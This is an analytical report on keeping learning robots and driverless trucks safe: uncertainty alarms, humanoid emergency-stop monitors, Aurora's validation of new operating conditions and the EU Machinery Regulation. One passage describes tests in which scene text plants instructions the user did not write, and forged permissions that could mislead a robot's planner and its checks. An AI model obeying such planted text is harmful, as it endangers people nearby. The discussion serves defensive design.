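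People can provide these judgements without putting a rule into words. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, people watch simulated runs and stop each one when it first becomes unsafe. The suspect region that triggers the backup controller is derived from these stops. This could help with a surgical robot, for example, because it is hard to write down how the robot may safely press on soft tissue.

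### Who may tighten a limit, and who may loosen it

The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that a safety specification should state what is protected, what counts as a hazard, when the condition must hold and what authority the robot has. An instruction like "Not there" doesn't specify most of this, or show whether the speaker is allowed to set rules for the site.

In the method by Santos and colleagues, each new instruction can only add to the forbidden area. A misunderstood instruction may stop the robot from doing its job, but it cannot open a forbidden area, so it is reasonable to accept restrictions from almost anyone nearby. However, restrictions accumulate, and a robot that can never remove one may eventually have no route left.

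Someone needs the authority to lift restrictions. Suppose a cleaner reports detergent in the hospital corridor, and the delivery robot slows down. If the cleaner later reports that the floor is clean and dry, the robot could return to 1 metre per second, its validated speed on dry floors. But nobody's word should raise the limit to 1.5 metres per second, because a report about the floor isn't evidence of how the robot's skill performs at that speed.

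A report that loosens a limit, such as "the floor is dry", also needs a location and an expiry time, since someone may mop again an hour later. Weather reports need both too. If one "dry" report in 50 is wrong and the robot checks nothing else, it will enter a wet corridor at full speed after each wrong one. A gentle braking test before it speeds up would catch many of these mistakes.

Some systems try to keep the person giving the task from influencing the safety rules. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive rules for a site from six fixed principles, such as never physically harming anyone, before the model receives the user's instruction. In tests on robot plans, no harmful instruction succeeded, and the system achieved the safe goal in 83.5 percent of 97 long tasks that mixed safe and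 unsafe requests.

The separation is incomplete because a later step removes any rule that would make a legitimate part of the task impossible. If the system wrongly judges a request to be legitimate, it may remove the rule that should have blocked the request. A stricter design would refuse that part of the task until someone with authority over the rule changed it.

False information can also be deliberate. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes tests in which a note in the scene contains an instruction that the robot's user did not write. Its system checks the task, each action and each irreversible step against a safety policy in plain language, and it reduced harm with all six AI models tested. Users can adapt the policy to their site. But the planner and the checks all use the same policy, so a false permission written into it could mislead them all at once.

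A robot should therefore treat words it reads in a scene as information about the scene, not as site rules. The site also needs to verify who changes a rule and record each change, so that someone can find and remove a false entry before it affects later jobs. A forged restriction is usually less dangerous than a forged permission, but it can still make a robot stop while holding something heavy above a person.

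## Stopping when unsure, and when stopping is itself unsafe: TUM and PRISM

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it protects a robot only if the robot notices trouble in time and can stop safely from where it is. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have worked on detecting trouble. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens has studied when a humanoid can stop safely.

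TUM's press release, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), published by the science news service idw, describes a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model. When the robot is unsure what to do, it stops and waits. A person then works through the movement with it, and the researchers retrain the model on the new data. They store each new skill in a separate add-on to the network so that it doesn't overwrite older skills. The team's research papers test these steps separately.

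### Measuring uncertainty with two copies of a policy

Many vision-language-action models produce movements by flow matching. The network starts with random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements over several steps (ten in TUM's experiments). At each step it calculates a velocity, which determines how the numbers change.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations in different random orders. They then give both copies the same camera images and instruction and compare the velocities. Where the demonstrations cover a situation well, the copies should respond in much the same way. Where there are few demonstrations, each copy fills the gap differently. The uncertainty score is the average, over the ten steps, of

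s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities, and s rises from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (the finished movement). A disagreement at s = 0.8 counts 16 times as much as an equal one at s = 0.2. The weights come from a theorem that links velocity differences to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The variety of movements that a single policy proposes would be a poor measure of uncertainty. If half the demonstrators moved a cup around the left of an obstacle and half around the right, a good policy will propose both routes. Two good copies will each propose both routes, and their velocities will agree. But the copies, like SOOPER's networks, can agree and still be wrong.

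### Setting the threshold

To set the limit on acceptable disagreement, the researchers recorded ten successful runs of each real-world task in familiar conditions. They took the highest disagreement score from each run and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. In later runs, the first score above the threshold triggers an alarm.

Setting the threshold from successful runs avoids the need to record failures, which could damage the robot or its surroundings. But successful runs only show how high the score gets when the robot succeeds. The threshold can therefore limit false alarms in familiar conditions, but it can't guarantee that the robot will notice a failure.

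The team tested the alarm on a real arm with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. The arm succeeded in 85 of 152 runs.

| Task | Failures missed | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 14% | 29% |
| Stack a bowl on three others | 36% | 1% |
| Put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it | 70% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 13% |

If the average rates applied to all 152 runs, the alarm would catch about 40 of the 67 failures and interrupt 11 of the 85 successes. The robot would still fail in about 27 percent of the runs where the alarm did not go off, compared with 44 percent of all runs. The alarm is therefore informative, but its not going off is weak evidence that the robot can do the task.

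Correct alarms came late, on average after about half the length of the longest run. By then the arm may already be holding something. The experiment measured only the alarms, not whether stopping or human help prevented harm. The researchers could tell that an alarm was false only because the robot had completed the task.

Reacting to everything unfamiliar would catch more failures but interrupt the robot too often. In the same tests, two detectors that responded only to unfamiliar observations caught 90 and 98 percent of failures but also flagged 51 and 60 percent of successes.

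*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, an earlier TUM system. FIPER raises an alarm only when both recent observations differ from those in successful runs and the policy's proposed actions are scattered instead of forming clear groups. The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks.

| Rule for an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
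|---|---|---|
| Both signs, best overall threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% |
| Either sign, best overall threshold for FIPER | 100% | 95% |

The guarantee limits only false alarms, and only in familiar conditions. It doesn't apply to the threshold with the best overall results. For tasks where a failure could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest responding to either sign, with a less sensitive threshold than the one in the last row. That version caught 93 percent of failures and flagged 57 percent of successes.

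### Training where the robot is unsure

The uncertainty score can also help decide what a person should demonstrate. TUM's method, SAVE, scores a set of possible starting scenes for each task. It picks a task at random, favouring those with high average uncertainty, and requests a demonstration from that task's most uncertain scene. In one simulated test, a task twice as uncertain as another was 5.7 times as likely to be picked.

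SAVE therefore requests help before the robot starts a task. In the press release, a person helps after the robot has stopped, so their demonstrations could cover difficulties that are not visible in the starting scene.

In simulation with one model, SAVE needed 50 percent fewer demonstrations than random selection to reach the same success rate, and 22 percent fewer than the next-best measure of uncertainty. On the real arm, SAVE's average success rate after 150 demonstrations was 47 percent, compared with 39 percent for random selection, the next-best method. These rates include partial credit for partly completed tasks. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match SAVE's results, when they matched them at all.

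In the press release, Ralf Römer says training can be reduced by up to 20 percent. Reaching a given success rate with 120 demonstrations instead of 150 would be a 20 percent reduction, so his figure fits the results on the real arm better than those in simulation. The release doesn't show how he calculated it.

Training a second copy of the policy may be unnecessary. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable results in simulation from a single policy. The method uses a Gaussian process to measure how far the policy's internal representation of a scene lies from those of its training examples. This measure was up to about 50 times faster to calculate than the disagreement between two policies. Measuring the camera images and the instruction separately can also show which one is unfamiliar, and that would help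 the person who comes to assist.

Their analysis also shows a weakness in the usual simulated test of uncertainty scores, which mainly measures how well a score identifies tasks with too few demonstrations. It is a much weaker measure of how well the score identifies situations within a task that are likely to go wrong, because chance differences between runs hide the pattern. TUM's own results are consistent with this, since choosing tasks by uncertainty raised the success rate by 11.1 percentage points while choosing starting scenes by uncertainty added only 3.4. The score may therefore be more useful for choosing what to teach than for deciding when to stop mid-task.

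### Keeping old skills in adapters

Retraining a network on a new task can make it worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, avoid changing the old weights. For each new task, they add small networks called adapters beside selected layers and train only the additions. An adapter's output is added to that of the original layer:

output = original layer(x) + adapter(x)

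The robot must also choose the right adapter without being told which task it is doing. For each task, CLARE trains small networks to compress and reconstruct the signals entering those layers. These networks are most accurate on signals from their own task. If the network for the drawer task has an error of 0.2 and the one for the bowl task has an error of 0.6, CLARE uses the drawer adapter.

The researchers taught the policy ten long tasks in simulation and five on a real arm, one after another. In the table, "later loss" is the average drop in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

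| Method | New-task success, simulated | Later loss, simulated | New-task success, real arm | Later loss, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole network | 76% | 75 | 68% | 80 |
| Mix in old training data | 77% | 23 | 60% | 17 |
| CLARE | 75% | 2 | 62% | −3 |

In simulation, CLARE learned new tasks about as well as the alternatives and forgot almost nothing. Each task added about 2 percent to the model's size. In a longer simulated test, it learned and retained 40 tasks.

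An adapter preserves a skill at whatever level it has reached, which may be low. The arm put a moka pot on a stove in 2 of 10 runs at first, 5 of 10 one stage later, and 3 of 10 after all five real tasks, although nobody had retrained the moka-pot adapters. With so few runs, chance could easily explain these changes.

Old skills still need retesting. Each new task adds another candidate to the selection step, so an old situation could activate the wrong adapter even though the old weights haven't changed. CLARE also always chooses the closest match and can't reject them all, so something else has to stop the robot when no adapter fits.

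The uncertainty score could do that, but the papers don't test the combination. SAVE prevented forgetting in its experiments by mixing old data into the training, and CLARE didn't use uncertainty to choose the demonstrations in its experiments. The individual results are promising, but they don't give an error rate for the whole cycle described in the press release.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

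An arm on a fixed base can usually stop where it is, and pressing its emergency button halts it by cutting the power. A humanoid's feet can push against the floor but cannot grip it, so the robot needs power to balance. If its joints lose power, it collapses and may fall on someone.

A humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to be a controlled movement. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the robot moves into a stable standing pose with its arms in a set position. Operators can then attach a support harness and switch the robot off.

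Changliu Liu, who leads the Carnegie Mellon group, warns in the university's Robotics Institute article *Knowing Their Limits* that returning to the standing pose isn't always safe, since the robot may be close to people, on a slippery floor or holding an object.

Sun and colleagues define safe stoppability as a probability:

V(x) = probability that a stop started in state x succeeds

A stop succeeds if the robot reaches the standing pose within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding a joint limit. A state x is safely stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a level of confidence the engineers choose. If α is 0.95, a state qualifies when at least 95 percent of stops from it would succeed.

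Whether stopping is safe depends on the stop procedure as well as the robot's state. A robot leaning over a conveyor might hit it by lowering its arms immediately but avoid it by stepping back first.

### Mapping where the stop works

The team used a Unitree G1, the same humanoid model as in Li's filter experiments. Its task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. The G1 has 29 joints, too many for the grid calculation that produced the quadrotor's safe set, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. They call the training method PRISM.

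PRISM takes moments from recorded runs of the task, starts a simulator in each of those states and triggers the stop. The result becomes a training label. After each round of training, PRISM finds the kinds of states where the network's predictions are worst, then samples those densely and the rest sparsely in the next runs.

The simulated training began with three task runs and added three more in each of 17 rounds. The final training set had 7,339 simulated stops from 54 runs.

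The stop failed in about 28 percent of moments sampled evenly from the simulated task and about 35 percent of states recorded on the real robot. In most failures, the legs stayed in place while the upper body hit something on its way to the standing pose. The researchers had trained the stop procedure without obstacles, so it had no way to avoid the conveyor. Stopping was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and mostly safe while it was walking.

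### Error rates and the robot test

The table compares PRISM with networks trained on evenly sampled moments.

| States tested | Training method | Simulated stops used | Unstoppable states caught | Stoppable states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 87.9% | 5.7% |
| Simulated | Even sampling, 30 runs | 7,212 | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| Simulated | Even sampling, 54 runs | 12,564 | 89.2% | 5.2% |
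| Real robot | PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 94.1% | 30.0% |
| Real robot | Even sampling, 20 runs | 4,169 | 88.7% | 17.8% |
| Real robot | Even sampling, 33 runs | 6,820 | 93.3% | 22.7% |

In simulation, PRISM nearly matched the largest training set with about 42 percent fewer stops. It also outperformed the similar-sized set, but it used almost twice as many task runs, so some of the improvement may come from that extra variety.

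In the real-robot test, the researchers recorded the robot's states during five new runs of the task, loaded them into the simulator and triggered emergency stops there to determine the correct answers. The obstacles were also virtual, and a headset displayed them around the robot. The 94.1 percent figure therefore measures how well the network predicted the simulator's results for states that a real robot had reached, not how often a real stop would have succeeded.

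False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Suppose 35 of every 100 moments are unstoppable. At the rates in the real-robot test, PRISM would flag about 33 of them, along with 20 of the 65 stoppable ones, so the warning would be on more than half the time. About 4 percent of the moments it did not flag would be unstoppable.

Engineers can adjust this balance by changing the threshold. In a separate simulated test, the strictest threshold caught 99.4 percent of unstoppable states but wrongly flagged 38 percent of stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 percent meets Safety Integrity Level 2, an industrial grade for safety functions. The test is too limited to support this claim, because it covered one task in simulation and left out faults in the sensors, computer and motors.

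### The validated range of a fallback

PRISM currently warns a human operator that the robot may be unable to stop safely. Sun hopes that robots will eventually use it themselves to avoid risky states or spend less time in them.

If PRISM's warning came too late, a robot that stopped whenever it was warned would begin the stop from a state where stopping is likely to fail. A high α leaves some margin if the chance of success falls gradually, but in this task most stops either clearly worked or clearly failed. The robot would need either a warning before it reached a state from which it can't stop or, as Sun and colleagues suggest, a separate recovery policy that first moves it back to a state from which it can.

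A robot that stops when it is unsure has the same problem. A humanoid may well be least sure what to do while grasping an object from a conveyor, which is also when stopping was most dangerous in the PRISM study. It needs to assess both whether it can do the task and whether it can stop safely.

| | The stop should work | The stop may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is confident | Continue | Warn the operator and leave the state soon |
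| The policy is unsure | Stop and ask for help | Use a tested recovery movement, then stop |

Suppose an alarm detects 60 percent of failures in time, and stopping prevents the failure in 65 percent of those cases. The system would then prevent 39 percent of failures. Even a perfect alarm would raise that to only 65 percent.

A fallback therefore has its own validated range, and engineers have to test it separately from the skill it protects. GoSafeOpt limits its fallbacks to states near those in earlier safe trials, and SOOPER assumes that its cautious policy can take over within the cost budget. A robot that explores beyond its fallback's range is unprotected, even if its new skill is working well.

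That range can shrink when the floor changes. Sun and colleagues tested a PRISM network on simulated floors with a wider range of friction than in training, including much grippier ones. The share of unstoppable states rose from 30.5 to 36.8 percent, because the feet could no longer slip slightly during a sudden stop and the robot tipped over their edges. The network identified only 74.7 percent of those states, down from 88.8 percent. Overall, it misclassified about 9 of every 100 states as stoppable, up from about 3. Engineers should therefore test a humanoid's stop on a new floor before it practises there, even if the floor has better grip.

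## Adding night, rain and new routes to a driverless truck: Aurora

Like a humanoid, a heavy truck at highway speed cannot safely stop anywhere it likes, so the conditions in which it sets out matter. Aurora Innovation, a company in Pittsburgh, makes a self-driving system called the Aurora Driver for trucks that haul freight across the southern United States. The company began in April 2025 with one truck driving between Dallas and Houston by day in clear weather. Within ten months it had added night driving, dust storms, rain, fog, heavy wind and a route to Phoenix.

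Aurora's engineers change the software offline and test it, and the trucks that carry customers' freight enter a new condition only after the company has cleared it. Unlike SafeOpt's quadrotor and SOOPER's race car, these trucks do not explore, but they do contribute data. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes a cycle in which a larger fleet records more driving, which helps the engineers extend what the system can do.

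### What each release added

The table combines Aurora's own dates and mileages with trade-press reports on who was in the cab.

| Date | Newly validated | Person in the cab | Total driverless miles around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dallas–Houston by day in clear weather | Nobody at first, then an observer | 0 |
| July 2025 | Night on the same route | Observer | Over 20,000 |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, including dust storms | Observer | Over 100,000 |
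| February 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind; El Paso to Fort Worth; El Paso–Phoenix | Observer | Over 250,000 |
| March 2026 | Dallas–Laredo | Observer | About 370,000 |
| July 2026 | A new truck model with new sensors and software | Nobody in the new trucks | Nearly 440,000 |

Aurora treats each direction of a road as a separate route. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that the 600-mile run to El Paso opened westbound only. The return trip had to wait for the next release.

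Aurora's route counts include routes that had not passed validation. In its results release of 11 February, Aurora (2026) announced that it was tripling its driverless network to ten routes. These were five pairs of cities counted in both directions, and the Fort Worth–Phoenix pair joins two of the others end to end. Two of the ten had not passed validation: according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published the same day, trucks between Dallas and Laredo still ran under supervision. According to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), those two routes passed at the end of March, and the company counted 12 routes by May. The two new routes, to and from Oklahoma City, were also only supervised. Aurora therefore had eight validated routes in February and ten in May.

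The July release changed the vehicle as well as the software. The earlier laser sensor could detect objects more than 450 metres away, and the new one has a range of a kilometre, which a truck at 65 miles per hour takes about 34 seconds to cover. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the new trucks started between Dallas and Houston, Aurora's oldest route, with the rest of the network to follow. Aurora had said in May that its next software would also handle heavier rain and the full range of construction zones on its highway routes.

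In practice, an operational design domain includes the type of trailer as well as roads and weather. For a customer who moves sand from Monahans to Midland in West Texas, Aurora also had to validate a different type of trailer.

### Validated, but with someone in the cab

Aurora uses "driverless" for trips on which its system does all the driving, whether or not anyone is on board. Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers to return to the cabs a couple of weeks after the 2025 debut, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The observers stayed for more than a year. When the El Paso route opened, Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that freight runs without a driver in the cab were still not expected until the second quarter of 2026. Transport Topics' *Aurora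 Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) confirmed in February that a human was still on board.

John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance explained in Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) that a safety driver is there to intervene, while an observer does not interact with the vehicle. In February, the Fort Worth–Phoenix trucks carried observers. Trucks running to customers' own sites carried safety operators because Aurora had not yet validated those trips.

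If a safety operator grabs the wheel, the road record alone can't show whether the software would have crashed. A trip with an observer who never touches the controls does test the software, so Aurora can reasonably count those miles as driverless even though the cab is occupied. But they are weaker evidence about everything else a driver does, such as protecting a broken-down truck. Federal rules call for someone to put out reflective triangles or flares, and Aurora supports a bill that would let flashing lights on the cab replace them.

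On its July 2026 earnings call, Aurora (2026) said that the new trucks were running with nobody behind the wheel, including on the Midland–Monahans sand route. Chief executive Chris Urmson said that 25 trucks were operating and that "a handful" were the new model, according to Transport Topics. Most of the 25 probably still had someone on board, because Paccar had no plans yet to take people out of its trucks and Volvo's were not due to start driverless work until early 2027.

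### How a condition gets cleared

Aurora has described the process in most detail for night driving. Its trucks had hauled freight in the dark for years with operators on board. Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) reports more than 3,000 night loads and 700,000 miles since the start of 2023, well above the total of all driverless miles up to June 2026. The operator acted as a safety filter on these trips, so the software could drive at night before anyone had to rely on it to do so safely alone.

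The engineers then took public data on several crashes of human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route, rebuilt the crashes in a simulator and put the Aurora Driver in the truck's place. They also created variations with a different time of day, vehicle size, distance or speed. The company used the results, together with its other evidence, to decide that the system was "acceptably safe" for public roads at night.

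The February 2026 release went through more than four million tests before Aurora cleared it. In July 2025, the company had planned to validate rain and heavy wind by the end of the year, but by October it had moved them to a January release, a couple of weeks later than expected (Trucking Dive, 2025). This suggests that Aurora is willing to postpone a condition, though Trucking Dive did not report whether failed tests caused the delay.

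Validation also takes trucks away from paying work. Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025 and cut that number in early 2026, partly to free capacity for validating new routes.

To drive a new route, a truck needs a detailed map and the right skills. Aurora's software can now build much of the map from a single manual drive. For the skills, the company relies on what it calls the "self-similarity" of American interstate highways, meaning that a system able to drive one can drive most others. This helps explain how the Dallas–Laredo route, which runs more than 400 miles through Waco, Austin and San Antonio, went from its first supervised runs to validation in six weeks.

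The hospital robot needed an argument of this kind to apply its dry-floor results to a wet floor. For trucks, the argument is fairly strong for features that highways share, such as lane markings, ramps and signs, but weaker for local hazards. The Dallas–Houston results could not show how a truck should behave in a West Texas dust storm, and Aurora validated that separately.

### At the edge of the operating range

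If a truck on the El Paso route meets a dust storm, the system slows down and, if necessary, pulls over or leaves the highway to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The Aurora Driver is a Level 4 system on the industry's scale of automation, and Sova told Overdrive that such a system must either keep operating safely or reach that condition without human help.

Pulling over can be dangerous because other drivers may not see a truck parked on the shoulder in thick dust. The truck can avoid this by leaving the highway if an exit is within reach. The safest response is often not to depart, but that is possible only when the bad weather is forecast before the trip.

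Bad weather of all kinds constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time in 2025. If that meant trucks were parked for 40 percent of the week, a truck cleared for day and night could run for about 100 of the 168 hours. One cleared only for daytime could run for about 50, assuming bad weather was spread evenly over the day. Overdrive describes the fleet as "sidelined" for that 40 percent, but Aurora's own word is "constrained", which could include late departures and slower trips, so the real loss may have been smaller.

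The rain release should recover much of this time, but only in the weather it covers. In May 2026, Aurora was still working on "more severe rain". A truck validated for rain also still has to detect when the rain has become too heavy.

### What 440,000 miles can show

By the end of June 2026, the trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles with no collisions that Aurora attributed to its system. Treating each mile as a separate trial, the 3/n rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of about one attributed collision per 147,000 miles. The busiest trucks, which haul for the carrier Werner, were each on course to drive more than 225,000 miles a year. At that mileage, the record is still consistent with up to about 1.5 attributed collisions per truck per year.

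The word "attributed" also matters because it leaves out collisions that Aurora itself judges to be someone else's fault. If a truck brakes for no good reason and a car hits it from behind, people could disagree about the cause.

The miles are much weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In a slide presentation, Aurora (2026) cites 5,900 deaths in large-truck accidents in the United States in 2022. American large trucks drive very roughly 300 billion miles a year, so this is about 2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 50 million. The rate of fatal crashes is slightly lower, since some crashes kill more than one person.

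If Aurora's trucks have been in no fatal crashes of any kind, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 680 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 340 times the human rate. The next table shows how likely it would be to see no fatal crashes if the trucks were as dangerous as human-driven ones, or much more dangerous.

| True rate of fatal crashes | Chance of none in 440,000 miles |
|---|---|
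| Same as human drivers | 99% |
| 10 times as high | 92% |
| 100 times as high | 41% |
| 340 times as high | 5% |

A system ten times as deadly as a human driver would very probably also have had no fatal crashes over the distance Aurora has driven. Aurora would need to drive about 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatal-crash rate is below 2 per 100 million miles. It has driven about 0.3 percent of that distance. The 200 trucks it plans to have by the end of 2026 could drive the full distance in a little over three years if they all drove as much as Werner's.

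Even then, the result would combine several versions of the system. Aurora cleared four software releases in the first ten months and has since changed the sensors and the truck. Adding the miles together assumes that no new version was more dangerous than the last, which the miles were partly meant to test.

The total also combines miles driven in different conditions. Only about 190,000 of the miles came after the January total of 250,000, so the truck has driven fewer than 190,000 driverless miles in rain. If a tenth of those later miles were wet, a hypothetical share, the bound for rain would be one attributed collision per 6,300 miles. Night miles should also be counted separately, since by Aurora's figures 37 percent of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen after dark.

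Finally, the national average is an imperfect comparison because it includes driving on city streets, in old trucks and in storms that would have kept Aurora's trucks parked. Human drivers on Texas interstates in good weather may have a lower rate, and Aurora would need more miles to show that its trucks match that.

### What tests and a safety case can add

Since miles accumulate so slowly, Aurora relies mainly on simulation, which can repeat dangerous situations that a truck rarely meets. The rate of a given type of crash is

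crash rate = how often the situation occurs × how often the system fails in it

Suppose a pedestrian walks onto a dark highway in front of a truck once every 5 million miles, and the system fails to avoid them once in 100 times. The result would be one crash per 500 million miles. A test of 440,000 miles would have a 92 percent chance of including no such encounter. But 300 simulated encounters without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate at which the system fails to avoid the pedestrian.

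This only works if the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones and look like them to the sensors, and if the simulated encounters are a fair sample of real ones. Earlier research on robot arms gives some reason for caution, because simulated rates of safety violations hardly correlated with real ones. A company that has recorded millions of miles can check its simulator against them, but it has the fewest recordings of rare crashes.

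For the same reason, the 3/n rule does not apply to the four million tests. Engineers choose them, and many are probably small variations on one another. Aurora's announcement does not give the number of failures or the pass mark. The figure shows that Aurora tests on a large scale, but not how safe its trucks are.

Some tests concern the limits of the operating range. Simulated dust storms could show whether the system detects dust early enough to reach an exit, or keeps driving because the dust resembles light fog. Aurora should almost never have to learn this from a customer's truck on the road.

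A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim broken down until evidence can support it. "The truck can drive from Dallas to Houston at night" might depend on claims that it sees an unlit car in time (supported by supervised miles), that it can still stop after a sensor fails (supported by track tests with a disabled sensor), and that it recognises fog it can't handle (supported by recorded weather).

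The main benefit of a safety case over a mileage total is that a reviewer can see which claim has weak support. When Aurora adds rain, the engineers can also check which claims it affects. Braking distance and sensor range would need new evidence, while the procedure for a failed computer might not. The main weakness is that a safety case can leave out a hazard nobody thought of, just as SafeOpt could not avoid a danger that its score did not measure.

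### Who decides that the truck is ready

Aurora has a Safety Case Framework, runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough. It has strong financial reasons to widen the operating range, because it lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million and expects more than half of its 2026 revenue in the final quarter, after trucks without observers enter service. It also has strong reasons to be careful, because one serious crash could stop the programme. An outsider can't tell from either motive whether the threshold for "acceptably safe" is in the right place.

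Paccar's request for observers shows that a partner can impose a stricter limit than the developer would. The request affected only whether the cab could be empty, not what the software was validated to do. But Paccar was protecting its own interests, and other truck makers can decide differently. Aurora avoided the restriction by buying trucks from International and having another company, Roush, fit them with Aurora's equipment.

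Aurora decided by itself to clear night driving in Texas, but a company in California also needs the state's permission to enlarge the area where it deploys driverless vehicles. A map of Waymo's driverless taxi service area in Northern California marks an expanded operational design domain that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025.

California's rules for driverless cars require an applicant to identify its operational design domain and the common conditions its vehicles cannot handle, such as fog, wet roads or construction zones. The applicant must certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain. It must also submit a summary of its testing and certify that, based on the results, it considers the vehicles safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles then decides whether to allow deployment in that domain.

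The state's approval is a real check, but it rests largely on the company's own evidence. Officials can refuse an application, ask for more information or notice that the tests do not match the roads requested. Approval does not mean that the state has measured the crash rate. Neither the state nor Aurora can measure the fatal-crash rate until the fleet has driven enough miles.

California opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks only in 2026. In its second-quarter results release, Aurora (2026) said it had applied to test there with a driver. The state requires this stage first, and Aurora's driverless miles elsewhere did not exempt it. By August, Aurora and a competitor, Kodiak, held the first permits to test autonomous trucks in the state, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The state issued the permits days after the Teamsters, a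 union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed.

Approving a domain does not determine how much a company may change the software used there before someone has to review it again. European machinery law has to settle the same question for machines that keep learning.

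## Legal limits on machines that keep learning: the EU Machinery Regulation

Aurora's engineers finish each software change before a truck relies on it. A warehouse robot that learns from every parcel, by contrast, may behave differently on Friday than it did when it passed its last test on Monday. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), allows manufacturers to sell such robots but requires them to set safety limits in advance and prevent the robots from exceeding those limits as they learn.

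The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The first published version gave the date as 14 January, but the EU corrected it, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview by the safety-compliance software company IBF Solutions. A July 2026 amendment did not change the date, and a later Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms it. No authority has enforced the rules on learning yet, so parts of what follows are interpretation.

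The regulation applies to most industrial robots. It excludes road vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. It therefore does not limit how often a purpose-built laboratory pendulum may fail.

### Foreseeing what the machine will learn

Annex III of the regulation sets out the health and safety requirements. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which sets out the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. The manufacturer must then design hazards out where possible, add protective measures next, and warn users about the remaining risks last. For a machine that learns, the assessment must include hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale.

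Suppose a robot arm moves parcels from a bin to a conveyor and learns faster grasps as it works. A scanner stops the arm when a person comes within 1.2 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres and is still out of the arm's reach. If the arm learns to move faster and so needs 0.8 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.28 metres and can walk into it while it is still moving.

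Once the arm has learned to move faster, the scanner's setting is no longer safe, even though nobody has changed it. A manufacturer that sells an arm designed to get faster can foresee this problem and could cap the arm's speed or choose a scanner distance that is safe at the highest speed the arm could learn.

This duty covers only what the manufacturer can foresee, and even experts can miss hazards. The researchers who tuned a quadrotor with SafeOpt, for example, did not expect a good tracking score to lead to a crash. If a hazard is discovered later and the manufacturer has reason to believe that the arm does not comply with the rules, the manufacturer must correct the arm, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

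### Limits that learning may not move

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions, such as the scanner's stop, during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the machine's "learning phase". The section later repeats this ban without mentioning safety functions, so the ban probably also covers an ordinary speed setting.

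A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must meet further requirements. Its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation doesn't specify how they should correct it, but for the arm, restoring an earlier version of the grasping software might be enough.

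How much the arm may learn depends on how the manufacturer defines its task. Defining it as "moving parcels of up to 5 kilograms from this bin to this conveyor" allows the arm to learn new grips but not how to open boxes. The manufacturer could define the task as "handling goods", but it would then have to assess the hazards of every activity that covers. A household robot that learns missing skills in the middle of a job, as the one in CHASE does, would need a very broad definition, which would make the risk assessment difficult.

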